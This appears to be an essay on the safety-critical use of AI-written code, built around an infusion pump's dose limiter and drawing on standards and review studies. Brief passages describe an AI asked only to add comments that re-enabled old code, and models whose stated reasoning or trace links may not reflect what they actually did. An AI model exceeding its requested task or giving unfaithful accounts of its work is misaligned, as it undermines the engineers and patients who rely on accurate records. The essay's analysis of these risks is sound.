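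Myklebust, Stålhane and colleagues write in *Scrum, documentation and the IEC 61508-3:2010 software standard* that IEC 61508's documentation must show that the project performed all the required activities. An assessment template from the 61508 Association (2023) similarly checks for the details, approval and justification of every modification, with a reference to its impact analysis. An agent can rewrite a module in seconds, but the record also has to show that someone considered what else the change would affect.

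### Whether AI can write the records too

Advocates reply that AI can produce the paperwork as well. Language models can draft plans, explain design choices and link requirements to code. This could save a lot of work, since Myklebust and colleagues report that documents have taken up as much as half of project resources in some cases. They also identify many records that ordinary tools can generate, such as logs from requirements and testing tools. The study *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models* compared AI-generated safety documents with those of experienced engineers and found the models promising as aids to documentation and traceability, but not a replacement for expertise.

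An AI agent could keep better records than most human programmers do, because it can save every prompt, edit and test run, with the time and the model version.

Opponents can accept such logs, because software creates them as the events happen. They object to accounts that a model writes afterwards. Myklebust and colleagues would accept a photograph of a whiteboard, with the date and a list of participants, as a record of a design discussion. The photograph is informal, but it shows that people met and considered the design. If a model reads the finished pump code and writes minutes for a design meeting, the minutes may fit the code even though no meeting took place.

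Explanations have the same problem. If asked why the pump reads its total twice, a model will probably answer that the second reading protects against a half-finished update. An engineer can check whether such an update is possible. If it is, the team has learned something true about the program and can write a proper requirement for the protection, but it still has no evidence that anyone considered the hazard when the code was written.

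A person can later check a model's trace link by comparing the code with the requirement. But a model told to link every line to a requirement may do so even where the connection is weak. That would hide unrequested code, which backward tracing is meant to reveal.

Saving the model's reasoning would not fully solve this, because the displayed steps may not match the path the model followed. Sherwood (2026) raised this question in *Bugs in LLM generated proofs* after another member of the System Safety list praised models that show their reasoning. A log of an agent's edits is therefore stronger evidence than its stated reasons for them.

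In the most ambitious version of the reply, models write or assess the assurance case itself. NASA researchers Graydon and Lehman (2025) surveyed 14 works on this idea in *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*. Only eight described a study of whether the idea worked. In some, researchers quizzed a model about the notation for assurance cases, although the answers are in online manuals. In others, they checked whether a model could reproduce parts of arguments that people had already written. In one, a model looked for defeaters (possible reasons to doubt a claim) for 58 propositions about the Large Hadron Collider, and fully matched more than half of those people had listed.

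Graydon and Lehman found no evidence that the models' ability generalises to full safety arguments in any domain. The examples came from papers older than the models' training cut-off, so a model might have been repeating what it had seen. They were also small academic cases that left out much of what real certification requires. Newer models would presumably score higher on the same exercises, but both flaws would remain.

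Their wider objection is that thinking is the hard part of an assurance case. Automation might save some typing, but it might also tempt people to stop thinking too soon. Supervising a model's argument is a different task from building one, and nobody knows how well people do it. They therefore want experiments on the people as well as the tools, and suggest comparing AI with cheaper aids such as checklists of common defeaters.

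Bloomfield (2025) explains in *People struggle to produce good assurance cases* why the effort of producing a safety case may be valuable in itself. Britain's nuclear safety principles treat a safety case as a way of showing understanding. A firm that sees the case only as a document will automate as much of it as possible. But if engineers come to understand the system by struggling with the case, that automation removes much of the benefit.

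Bloomfield also tested how faithfully a model handles the wording of such cases by having Gemini Pro translate 285 claims from real cases into simple logical statements and then back into English. The meaning changed or disappeared in 36 of them, about 13 per cent. One claim lost the clause "necessary to support safe operations". Translating back revealed many of these losses, but it could also make a mistake look correct if the model misread the original and then reproduced its misreading. The test used an early 2025 model and an output format too simple for some of the claims, so the error rate is weak evidence about current systems. Hidden mistakes are a more lasting concern, because AI-written records can agree with one another and still be wrong.

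None of this rules out using AI on the records. Bloomfield found that asking two models for defeaters gave useful second opinions, although it could also displace real thinking. Siddique (2026) argues in *The Competence Shadow* that the effect depends largely on the order of work. When engineers start from an AI-written safety analysis, its categories frame their search, they spend their time checking what it contains, and they doubt any hazard it omits. Managers who see a draft appear in minutes may also allow less time. These four effects multiply in Siddique's model, so if each cut an engineer's chance of finding a hazard by a tenth, together they would cut it by about a third (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66).

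The theory has little direct measurement behind it, and Siddique developed it for safety analysis, which he considers harder to check than code. But it leads to a practical rule that engineers should do their own analysis before asking the AI what they have missed. For the pump, they would decide how the function handles clock changes and partial updates and write down their reasons before asking a model for code. That order would answer most of the opponents' objections, but the firm would still be paying people to do the design work.

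## The case for deciding by criticality

A firm can spend less on design work and checking in some parts of a product than in others. People who hold the middle position would accept AI-written code with ordinary checks where its failure could do little harm, and demand more checking as the possible harm grows.

The argument depends on expected harm. Let p be the probability that a defect gets past the checks and causes a failure, and h the harm if it does. To keep the risk of every part below the same limit R, the firm needs

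p ≤ R / h

A function that could kill a patient therefore needs a far smaller p than one that could only inconvenience a technician. Aviation already applies this reasoning to whole systems. Rapita Systems lists a maximum rate of 10⁻⁵ per flight hour for a major failure and 10⁻⁹ for a catastrophic one. Nobody can measure p that precisely for a piece of software, so the standards prescribe amounts of work instead.

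Deciding by criticality also costs less than checking all the code strictly. Suppose that 5 per cent of a pump's code is safety-critical, and that strict checking costs ten times as much per line as ordinary checking. If ordinary checking of the whole program costs 1 unit, strict checking of the whole program costs 10. Checking the critical part strictly and the rest ordinarily costs (0.05 × 10) + (0.95 × 1) = 1.45. The firm could spend some of the difference on a second reviewer for the dose limiter.

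The middle position also partly answers the opponents' worry about lost design intent. If nobody knows why a log viewer sorts its entries in an odd way, the team can throw the viewer away and generate another, but it can't do that with the dose limiter.

### How aviation grades the work

DO-178C sets more objectives for more critical software and requires someone independent to meet more of them. Umer gives the totals and the coverage rules.

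| Level | Effect of a failure | Objectives | Of which need independence | Structural coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Loss of the aircraft, many deaths | 71 | 30 | MC/DC |
| B | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 69 | 18 | Decision |
| C | Crew less able to cope, physical distress | 62 | 5 | Statement |
| D | Slightly more work or less comfort | 26 | 2 | None |

Published counts of the objectives that require independence differ. The table shows the usual figures, but Rapita Systems lists 33, 21, 8 and 5 for levels A to D, three more at each level. The usual figures fit the NASA reconstruction by Holloway and Graydon better, because it lists independence among level B's additions. At levels C and D, only quality assurance objectives require independence.

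The largest increase in work is from level D to level C, which adds 36 objectives. At level D, the developer must show that the finished program meets its high-level requirements, but does not have to compare the source code with low-level requirements. An AI-written level D program could therefore satisfy DO-178C without anyone reading its code closely, just as a hand-written one could. At level C, someone must review the code, but that can be the developer who wrote it. From level B upwards, an independent person must do much of the checking.

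### Medical device classes

To choose a software safety class under IEC 62304, the manufacturer must assume that the software will fail. MathWorks explains that the manufacturer then identifies the worst hazardous situation the failure could cause, and may take into account risk controls outside the software.

| Class | Worst harm | Design the maker must write | Checks on each unit |
|---|---|---|---|
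| A | No injury | Requirements only | None |
| B | Injury that is not serious | Also an architecture, divided into units | Verification against criteria the maker sets |
| C | Death or serious injury | Also a detailed design of each unit and its interfaces | Also criteria such as fault handling, initialisation of variables and memory overflow |

According to the Johner Institute, a German consultancy for device makers, the maker of class A software only has to document the software requirements and the release. LDRA's *IEC 62304 (Medical Device Software Compliance) 2006* (2023), a white paper from a vendor of testing tools, lists the detailed design of each unit as a class C task. A unit is the smallest piece into which the maker divides the program.

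The class C design rule is probably the standard's most useful requirement for AI-written code, because when engineers write the design before they prompt a model, the reviewer has something exact to compare with the code. In class B, the maker may leave details such as how to handle clock changes to the model and check only the result.

The rule has a gap, though, because under IEC's *Amendment 1* (2015) the manufacturer decides how finely to divide the software. A manufacturer could treat a three-thousand-line module written by a model as one unit and cover it with one page of design documentation. Class C protects patients much better when the manufacturer also keeps units small.

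The classes may change. NSF's *IEC 62304, Draft of the 2nd Edition* (2025) reports that the draft replaces them with two levels and merges B and C into the upper one. In July 2026 the Johner Institute wrote that the working group had dealt with almost 1,500 comments and might not publish until 2029. A German committee is discussing whether makers could use their own development plans to bring back something like B and C within the upper level. IntuitionLabs' *IEC 62304 Edition 2* (2026) notes that a draft cannot replace the published edition in a conformity claim, so the three classes stay in force until the new edition is published.

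### What FDA wants to see

FDA uses two documentation levels for submissions before sale, Basic and Enhanced. Enhanced applies when a flaw in any of the device's software functions could create a probable risk of death or serious injury. FDA puts a forehead thermometer and an electric breast pump at Basic, and a ventilator and a hospital infusion pump at Enhanced. The risk has to come from the software, so a system that measures pressure in the pulmonary artery can stay at Basic even though it is in the highest device class. Its risk of death or serious injury comes from the implant's hardware and the procedure to insert it, not from the software in the external reader.

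At the Basic level, the maker summarises its unit and integration tests and sends only its system-level tests in full. The Enhanced level also requires all the unit and integration test protocols and reports, complete plans for configuration management and maintenance, and the software design specification. FDA expects engineers to write that specification before the code, with enough detail to leave "minimal ad hoc design decisions". FDA also warns that it may question whether a maker controlled its design process if the maker compiles its design records long after the work. A team that asks a model for "a dose limiter" and documents the answer afterwards would raise the same question.

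FDA's scheme supports the middle position less than it appears to, because it sets one documentation level for the whole device. A harmless screen in an infusion pump doesn't reduce the documentation the pump needs. FDA also judges risk before any controls are applied, whereas IEC 62304 takes account of controls outside the software. If a mechanical valve limits the flow whatever the software does, the maker may be able to put the dose limiter in a lower class under IEC 62304, but the pump's submission still needs Enhanced documentation.

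FDA's older validation guidance varies the rigour by risk but keeps nearly all the steps. According to SoftwareCPR, an American consultancy, it essentially requires every element of validation whatever the risk. Johner, in *Software Safety Classes (IEC 62304) versus Levels of Concern (FDA)*, concludes that class A procedures no longer satisfy FDA and recommends working to class C throughout. This is a serious challenge to grading by module, and AI may even strengthen it by making class C documents easier to draft. But a class C design that a model drafts after writing the code adds very little assurance. A firm with few engineers may do better to have them write real designs for the critical units.

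### Software used in the factory

FDA's *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software* (2026) is more flexible about grading software by criticality. FDA issued this guidance in September 2025 and reissued it in February 2026. It covers the software a device maker uses to run its production and quality system, but not the device's own software. For example, a pump maker can use it for a program that tracks parts, but not for the pump's dose limiter.

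The guidance sorts each feature by whether its failure could foreseeably compromise safety. In one pair of examples, a system orders materials and delivers them to the production line. This feature is not a high process risk if a qualified person checks the materials before use, because that person should reject any that were mixed up. It becomes a high process risk if the system also does the checking.

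Human review lowers the grade in this example, and advocates want something similar for AI-written code. The analogy is limited because a trained person can recognise a wrong part fairly easily but may not as easily spot a wrong comparison in the middle of plausible code.

For low-risk features, FDA accepts informal testing. In its example of a spreadsheet that graphs quality problems, a tester tries the functions without a script and causes an error by mistakenly typing text into a number field. The manufacturer adds a rule that allows only numbers, tests again, and records what the spreadsheet is for, why the risk is low, what happened, who tested it and when. An AI-written spreadsheet could go through the same steps in an afternoon. *FDA finalizes device production and quality system software guidance* (Craven, 2025) reports that FDA's framework can also apply to AI tools that a manufacturer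 uses in production.

### Four pieces of pump software

For a PCA pump, the middle position might lead to the following grades and checks. The grades are illustrative, since each maker has to analyse its own device.

| Software | If it fails | Likely grade | Human checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log viewer on a service technician's laptop | The technician misreads a past event | Class A, if it counts as device software | The developer reads the code, compares the display with a known log and confirms that the viewer cannot write to the pump |
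| Script that tests the dose limiter | A faulty limiter passes | As critical as the decision that depends on it | An engineer who did not produce the limiter checks each expected result against the requirement and runs the script on a deliberately broken limiter |
| Alarm display on the pump | A nurse does not learn that the pump has stopped | Class B, or C if there is no other alarm | A second engineer reviews the code against a written design, and testers try several alarms at once on a real pump |
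| Dose limiter | Overdose | Class C | Engineers write the detailed design and its reasons first. An independent reviewer then reads every line, and another engineer writes tests and measures MC/DC |

The MC/DC check is borrowed from aviation because IEC 62304 sets no coverage measure. For the limiter, a cautious firm might also forbid AI-written code or add a formal proof.

The test script is the easiest of the four to grade wrongly, because it never reaches a patient and developers already like to hand this kind of work to AI. FDA guidance rates a function that generates test scripts for a production system as low risk, because it runs in a separate environment and its failure would only delay updates. That reasoning applies to a script that crashes, but a script that passes a faulty limiter does much more damage. The same guidance generally treats software that judges whether a product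 is acceptable, with little or no human review, as a high process risk.

### Keeping low-level code away from high-level code

Suppose the maker moves the log viewer from the laptop to the pump's own screen, where it shares a processor with the dose limiter. The viewer could now write past the end of its own memory and overwrite the dose total, take so much processor time that the limiter runs late, or lock the dose record while the limiter is waiting to read it. None of these errors would show up in a review of the limiter.

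ISO 26262 calls the absence of such effects "freedom from interference", meaning a failure in one element does not cascade into another and break a safety requirement. DO-178C uses the word "partitioning", and IEC 62304 uses "segregation". Engineers usually achieve it with hardware that blocks a program from writing outside its own memory, a scheduler that gives each program fixed time slots, and messages that carry a counter and a checksum so the receiver can detect lost or damaged data. Running the viewer on a separate processor is simpler to justify but costs more.

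Without separation, the whole system takes the level of its most critical part. In the earlier cost example, that would raise the total from 1.45 units to 10. Greenlight Guru's *IEC 62304 software safety classes* describes a similar rule for medical software, where modules may have different classes, but a module that contributes to a higher-class hazard must meet the higher standard. DO-178C also requires the software that does the partitioning to meet at least the highest level of any software it separates, so a firm shouldn't let a model write the scheduler with only the light checks used for the viewer.

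Partitioning suits AI-written code because its protection does not depend on who or what wrote the code. Memory protection stops a stray write whether a programmer or a language model caused it. It does not help with wrong data that arrives through a permitted channel. If an AI-written settings screen sends the hourly limit in the wrong unit, the message will pass its checksum and the limiter will enforce the wrong limit. The limiter needs its own plausibility check on the value, and someone has to review the settings screen as part of the dose-limiting function.

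### Wrong levels

A grade is reliable only if the maker correctly predicts how people will use the software. Nurses may start checking the log viewer before they approve another dose because it is convenient. An error in its time column could then contribute to an overdose, even though the maker had classed it as a service tool. FDA therefore asks makers to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, but they can still overlook some of it.

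Makers also have an incentive to choose the lower class, since IEC 62304 lets them count external controls and doing so saves work. The standard's wording has added to the problem. One question in its decision tree was whether a software failure would result in unacceptable risk. The Johner Institute calls the phrase almost absurd because it would leave only class A software possible. Regulators generally do not allow products with unacceptable risks on the market.

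Supporters of grading can reply that misjudged levels are an old problem that also affects hand-written code. They can also point out that aviation limits the developer's freedom to choose a level, because engineers set it in a system safety assessment before the software work starts. Umer notes that even a claim of level E needs a justification to the authority. Both replies are fair, but AI increases the risk. If small tools take almost no effort to produce, a firm will have many more of them under light checks, and a wrong grade on any of them does more damage than it would under uniform strict checking. A sensible firm would regrade a tool whenever someone finds a new use for it.

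### Agents that cross the boundaries

Grading by criticality assumes that a low-criticality task leads to a low-criticality change. AI agents weaken that assumption, because they can edit any file they have access to. *What Is “Vibe Coding” and Should I Use It to Create a Medical Device?*, by the device developer StarFish Medical, describes a developer who asked an AI only to write comments, a task that would be graded among the least risky. The AI also re-enabled an old, disabled line of code. The variable in that line hid another with the same name, and a calculation then returned zero.

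The same thing could happen to the pump. A technician wants the log viewer to show local time, and an agent changes the clock-reading function, which the dose limiter also uses. The viewer works and its tests pass. When the clocks go forward in spring, every dose already recorded looks an hour older than it is. A bolus given three hours and ten minutes ago appears to fall outside the four-hour period, so the limiter stops counting it and may allow one bolus too many.

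A partition in the finished pump would not prevent this error, because the agent changed code that the limiter also uses. The firm has to protect the source files separately. It can give the agent write access only to the viewer's files and set up version control to require a named engineer's approval before anyone merges a change to shared or critical files. Any function the limiter calls should have the limiter's class, whatever else uses it. StarFish Medical recommends similar controls, including human review of every difference between versions, and tells developers to discard AI-written code they do not understand, even if it works.

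With these controls in place, the firm grades each change by the most critical thing it can affect, regardless of the level of the original request. This seems the most defensible version of the middle position. It reduces the savings, though, because agents are most useful when they can work across a whole codebase, and much of a small device's code is shared.

Deciding by criticality also leaves the hardest case, the dose limiter, unresolved. From level C to level A, DO-178C adds only 9 objectives, but it requires independence for 25 more of them and moves from statement coverage to MC/DC. Most of the extra assurance therefore comes from independent code review and more thorough tests. If reviewers miss more in fluent AI-written code than in a colleague's, a higher level will lower p by less than it is meant to.

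## Whether human reviewers catch the defects

Advocates, opponents and those who would grade AI-written code by criticality all expect a person to read at least some of it. Advocates think reviewers stop most defects, while opponents suspect that someone faced with thousands of lines of plausible code will skim and approve it without catching much. Research on code review gives some support to both sides. How many defects reviewers catch depends largely on how much code they get, how fast they read it and what kind of defect it contains.

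### Formal inspections and reading speed

The belief that review keeps defects out of software goes back to IBM in the 1970s. Fagan's *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* described a systematic process in which each participant has a defined role and the team sorts the errors it finds into categories. According to O'Reilly's *Formal Inspections*, this differs from an ordinary review in that checklists direct participants to areas that caused problems in the past, and participants concentrate on finding defects rather than correcting them.

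Code inspection has worked well at finding defects. *Inspect Code* (Yoakum, 2019) reports that inspection can account for as much as 82 per cent of all the errors found in a program and takes about 15 per cent of development resources. That 82 per cent is a best case, and it leaves out errors that no method found. At NASA's Software Engineering Laboratory, engineers found about 3.3 defects per hour of inspection and 1.8 per hour of testing, according to IfSQ's *Inspection is nearly twice as fast*.

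How well reviewers catch defects depends heavily on how fast they read. Bell Labs modeled the relationship between inspection effort per thousand lines and effectiveness, using data from several hundred inspections and from later testing of the same code. *A Code Inspection Model for Software Quality Management and Prediction* (1988) describes how the model was then used to set recommended reading speeds.

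A later study of 2,500 reviews at Cisco produced more specific limits. Reviewers did best at about 300 lines an hour or less and became much less effective after about an hour, according to Dr. Dobb's. CM Crossroads gives 200 lines as a good size for one review and 400 as the absolute maximum, and it recommends staying under 500 lines an hour.

These limits are less precise than they look. Conley points out that the defect counts came from the discussions in 300 randomly chosen reviews. A defect meant any change to the code that would not have happened without the review, so a renamed variable would count. That may be why Dr. Dobb's tells reviewers to expect about 15 defects an hour, when NASA's inspectors found about three. The general pattern that reviewers find less when they hurry or get tired matters more than the exact 300-line limit.

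Most firms now use a lighter kind of review than Fagan's, and it still seems to help. Bavota and Russo (2015) cite research in which components with a high share of reviewed changes tended to need fewer fixes after release. This is a correlation, and teams that review more may be more careful in other ways.

### How people review AI-written code

Developers often accept AI-written code without reading all of it. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) reports a survey of more than 110 people, of whom only 25.0 per cent said they thoroughly read every line before running it. Most (73.3 per cent) ran the code and checked the output, and 20.7 per cent used peer review. Almost all (99.1 per cent) had at least once accepted AI-written code that later turned out to contain a subtle bug. Respondents who accepted code because it looked right reported such bugs more often (correlation 0.66).

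The 99.1 per cent sounds worse than it is, because most developers have probably also accepted a colleague's code with a subtle bug. The respondents were also describing their own work with AI, and an independent reviewer with a checklist and a requirement to compare the code against may behave differently.

Code reviewers say they are stricter with AI-written code. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners about pull requests, which are proposed changes that a colleague normally reviews before they join the main code. If doubts remained, 19.4 per cent would block a change by a person and 43.9 per cent would block one by an AI. For AI-written changes, respondents also relied less on test coverage and more on their own reasoning through the critical cases.

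Some records of actual reviews fit these answers. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which human reviewers went through 11.8 per cent more rounds for AI-written code than for human-written code.

Reviewers who intend to be stricter may not make better decisions. *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026) reports an experiment in which 385 participants reviewed a set of changes and accepted or rejected a proposed revision, which was sometimes correct and sometimes wrong. Some participants saw simple code and others complex code, and a label attributed the revision to a person or to an AI. Participants accepted wrong revisions more often when the code was complex. The label had no statistically supported effect.

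If that result holds more widely, a reviewer's main problem with a dose limiter would be its complexity, whether a person or an AI wrote it. The evidence on labelling code as AI-written is mixed, however. Rahman and colleagues describe a laboratory study of 28 people in which knowing that a language model had written the code increased some forms of checking and improved performance. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports that the participants were unreliable at recognising such code without help. It also warns that a label may stop attracting attention once nearly every change carries it.

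Habit may also reduce scrutiny. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI agents' pull requests on GitHub, a site where developers share code. From the first tenth of their reviews to the last, the approval rate rose from 27.9 to 42.4 per cent and the number of comments on specific lines fell by 22 per cent. Over roughly the same months, approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell.

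Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that reviewers became used to approving as their workload grew. But they did not measure the code's quality, and all four main agents received updates during the period, so approving more often may have been a sensible response to better code. However, approval rose with a reviewer's experience and hardly at all with the calendar date, whereas better agents should have affected new and experienced reviewers alike. Experience and date are hard to separate, though, because reviewers gain experience as time passes.

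Outside regulated industries, many AI-written changes get no human review. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that most AI-generated pull requests in a large GitHub dataset received no review, and that AI agents did most of the reviews that took place. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which covers 224 organisations, reports that human reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell for every type of change, including code written by people.

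A regulated firm must review its critical code, so it can't skip review altogether. But its engineers may arrive with the habit of cursory review, and a record that shows only an approval looks the same whether the reviewer spent an hour or a minute.

### One company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on what happens to review inside a firm. It studies a business software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling engineers' output with AI. The records cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

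| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer's load doubled. About half of pull requests received a human approval with no comment, both before and after the increase. A careful reviewer who finds no problems may also leave no comment, so a missing comment doesn't prove that the review was careless. But comments became rarer as the load doubled, which fits the opponents' view that approval is only a signature.

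The share of changes that developers later reverted fell slightly. Advocates can fairly point out that there was less human review and nothing visibly broke. He and colleagues interpret this result as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but say they cannot rule out hidden problems.

Reverts are a weak measure of hidden defects because someone has to notice a fault before anyone can revert the change that caused it. The company sells a platform that businesses use to support their customers, so people probably run into many of its faults in daily use. The pump's clock error, however, would stay invisible until the clocks went forward in spring, and would then affect only a patient who requested one bolus too many. Teams also often fix a faulty change with a new one instead of reverting it. He and colleagues looked for such fixes in the two weeks after a merge and found no sign of an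 increase, but they could not see whether a fix touched the same files as the original change.

The revert share can also mislead because it doesn't measure the total number of reverts. Reverts per developer rose by a factor of about 1.4, while all pull requests rose by a factor of about 1.8. If the proportion of defective changes stays the same, a product that receives twice as many changes also receives twice as many defects. For a patient, the number of defects in the pump matters more than the number per change.

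### How long it would take to read Bun

The time H that one person needs to read L lines at r lines an hour is

H = L / r

At the company that He and colleagues studied, each developer's 44 pull requests a month would total about 2,700 lines if all were of median size, and would take about nine hours to read. Large changes make the actual reading time longer, perhaps much longer, but a firm could plan for that by assigning more reviewers.

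Reviewing a whole program takes far longer. In May 2026, the creator of Bun, a widely used tool for running and building JavaScript programs, moved it from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days by directing up to 64 copies of Anthropic's Claude at a time. Sumner (2026) reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that the old code had 535,496 lines. At 300 lines an hour, reading that much code would take about 1,780 hours, or about 45 forty-hour weeks.

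Even that is optimistic, since reviewers get worse after about an hour. With four good hours a day, one reader would need about 89 weeks, and finishing in the same 11 days would take about 40 readers. The port added 1,009,272 lines to the project, nearly double the line count of the old code. At its fastest, Claude wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, so each minute of its output would take more than four hours to read.

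Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed about a year to do the port by hand, or roughly 150 working weeks of labour. Reading all the code would take between a third of that labour and all of it, depending on the line count and how many hours a day the reviewer reads. A firm that required a full reading might still save some labour, but it could not finish in 11 days.

Several other checks took the place of a full reading:

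- Bun's existing test suite contains more than a million assertions (individual checks of a result). It is written in a third language, so it ran unchanged on the new program, and Sumner's team skipped or deleted none of the tests.
- Two further copies of Claude reviewed each change and looked for reasons why it was wrong. They did not see the reasoning of the copy that wrote it.
- The Rust compiler rejects many memory errors that Zig allows.
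- Sumner checked that the AI reviewers were catching discrepancies and also read a lot of the old and new code side by side.

Sumner reports 19 known regressions (things the port broke), or about one for every 28,000 lines of the old code, and says the team has fixed them all. The new version also fixes 128 bugs from the old one. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes the model, but the result is still impressive.

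Two of the regressions suggest what a full human reading would have added. In one, an instruction sat inside a check that looks almost identical in both languages. Zig always runs the instruction, but Rust removes the whole check from the version that users install. Most of the regressions came from code that looks alike in the two languages but behaves differently, and a person comparing the two texts could easily miss them. If a pump's Rust code recorded each bolus inside such a check, the engineers' test version would count the doses and the shipped version would not.

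In the other, Claude left one limit at 64, where the old program used 2,048, with a comment marking the value as a stand-in. Large projects later hit the lower limit. Someone who read every line would have had a good chance of noticing that comment.

The same approach might suit a pump maker moving a proven program into a safer language, because the old program would serve as an exact reference and the old tests would still apply. A new dose limiter has no older version to compare with, so reviewers have only the requirement and their own understanding. Bun's users can report a crash and install an update, but a patient may receive an overdose before anyone finds the defect in a pump. If a firm let AI reviewers replace the human review that DO-178C requires, they would need to be qualified as tools, and they might also share the author's errors.

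### What reviewers find and what they miss

Reviewers mostly find problems that do not change what the program does. *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?* (Mäntylä and Lassenius) classified 759 defects from nine industrial and 23 student reviews. Three quarters had no effect on the software's visible behaviour, and fixing them made the code easier to understand or modify. That helps engineers who will maintain a pump's software for years, but a review that produces 40 comments may include only ten about the pump's behaviour.

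Some defects are also much easier to see than others, as the pump's code illustrates.

| Type of defect | Example in the pump | What the reviewer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Style | A misleading variable name | Read the line |
| Local logic | The code refuses a bolus that exactly reaches the limit, which the requirement allows | Compare the line with the requirement |
| Omission | Nothing handles a change of clock | Think of a case that no line mentions |
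| Wrong assumption | The settings screen sends millilitres and the limiter expects milligrams | Know what another part of the program does |
| Interaction between modules | A change for the log viewer alters the clock that the limiter uses | Look beyond the files in the change |

Review speed matters most for the first two rows. A reviewer reading 100 lines an hour will probably spot more wrong comparisons than one reading 600, but reading more slowly does not by itself help a reviewer think of a missing case.

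A small test of AI reviewers shows the same divide. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) had models review five short functions, each with one planted bug. The models caught the bug every time in three functions where the code still gave some sign of the intended rule. In a function that interpolates rates, the bug was the wrong interpolation method. All five reviews missed it, commented on sorting instead, and declared the function correct. Human reviewers bring knowledge that isn't in the code, but one who did not know the right method would have had no more to go on than the models.

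### Getting more out of reviewers

Firms can tell an agent to keep each change under 200 lines and to separate unrelated work. The Cisco limits support smaller changes, and so does the finding that people accept more wrong revisions in complex code. However, reviewers still have the same total amount to read, and splitting the work can make interactions harder to see. If the clock change and the log viewer's new display arrive as separate pull requests, each may look fine on its own.

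Checklists could help reviewers catch more omissions. A useful checklist for AI-written code would have reviewers look for what may be missing, such as what the function does after a power cut or a clock change, which unit each input uses, and which other functions call this one. It should also have them identify which requirement each condition serves.

Other proposals aim to direct reviewers' attention to the riskiest code. For *Trust-Calibrated Code Review*, Heander, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026) held workshops with 17 practitioners, who voted on which problems in reviewing AI-written changes were dangerous. Trust received 12 of the 17 votes. An agent presents every part of a change with the same confidence, so reviewers cannot tell where to look hardest and either read everything closely or trust too much. Heander and colleagues call the missing skill trust calibration, or matching the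 effort spent on each part to its risk.

Seven of the practitioners then helped design a review tool that takes the reviewer from an overview of the change to individual files with risk ratings, and then to small pieces of related code. One proposed rating treats lines that developers have rarely changed as riskier to alter. In a survey of 43 people who had only watched an animated demonstration of the tool, 63 per cent expected it to reduce their review effort. Nobody measured whether the tool helped reviewers find defects.

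Risk ranking fits well with criticality levels, since a pump maker already knows that the dose limiter deserves more review time than the log viewer. But a wrong ranking, like a wrong criticality level, directs reviewers away from the defect.

Firms can also add AI reviewers, which don't get tired and may notice things that people miss. At the company that He and colleagues studied, however, automated review replaced part of the human review within months. A regulated firm would have to prevent that with a rule, such as requiring human reviewers to record their findings before seeing the AI's. That rule would also guard against the framing effect that Siddique describes for safety analysis.

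*Generation and Verification* (Zinovyeva, Taleb and colleagues, 2026) presents a coding assistant built for the automotive supplier AUMOVIO, with separate tools to generate, edit and verify code. Developers decide when to run the automated verification tool, and can run it on any code, because the model that wrote a function is poorly suited to determining whether it needs checking. In a two-week pilot with nine developers, verification was the most-used tool, and the developers also ran it on code they had written themselves.

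In a separate automated comparison on 574 C functions, the AI-written code broke fewer of the rules than AUMOVIO's own production code. Zinovyeva and colleagues attribute this to the way their simple pattern checkers score code and do not claim that the AI-written code was better. The checkers cannot follow data from one function to another, so a clean result does not justify a less careful review.

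Firms could also measure their reviewers directly. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and taking a second look when someone approves a long run of changes. A firm could go further and plant known defects in AI-written code, on a separate copy, to see how many its reviewers catch. If they find all n of them, the firm can be 95 per cent confident that the true detection rate d for defects of that kind is at least

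d = 0.05^(1/n)

This gives about 86 per cent for 20 planted defects and about 95 per cent for 60. A car maker that rates its process TD1 under ISO 26262 is claiming high confidence that it would catch the model's errors, and few reviews produce evidence this direct. The planted defects would have to include omissions. For instance, the team could delete the lines that handle clock changes and see whether any reviewer notices they are missing.

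## What passing tests and full coverage show

A firm that doubts its reviewers can rely more on its tests, as the team that moved Bun to Rust did with more than a million automatic checks. The coverage tool then often reports 100 per cent, but how strongly that figure suggests that few errors remain depends on where the tests came from and what results they checked.

### Four tests out of eight

Suppose an infusion pump must stop if the rate is too high or the flow sensor is invalid, unless a nurse has confirmed that the infusion should continue. In code, this becomes one decision:

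(A or B) and not C

A stands for "rate too high", B for "sensor invalid" and C for "confirmed". Each is a condition, a true-or-false question with no "and", "or" or "not" inside it.

Statement coverage requires the tests to run every statement at least once. One test with a high rate, a valid sensor and no confirmation is enough here, because it makes the decision true and runs the line that stops the pump. Decision coverage also requires the decision to be false at least once, so the tester adds a second test with a normal rate. Both tests would still pass if the programmer had forgotten the sensor and the confirmation, because a program that checks only the rate gives the right answer in both.

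MC/DC takes more tests. For every condition, the tester needs two tests that differ only in that condition and end differently.

| Test | A: rate too high | B: sensor invalid | C: confirmed | Does the pump stop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | No | No |
| 2 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| 3 | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | No |

Tests 1 and 2 show the effect of the rate, tests 1 and 3 the effect of the sensor, and tests 2 and 4 the effect of the confirmation. These four of the eight possible combinations therefore achieve MC/DC.

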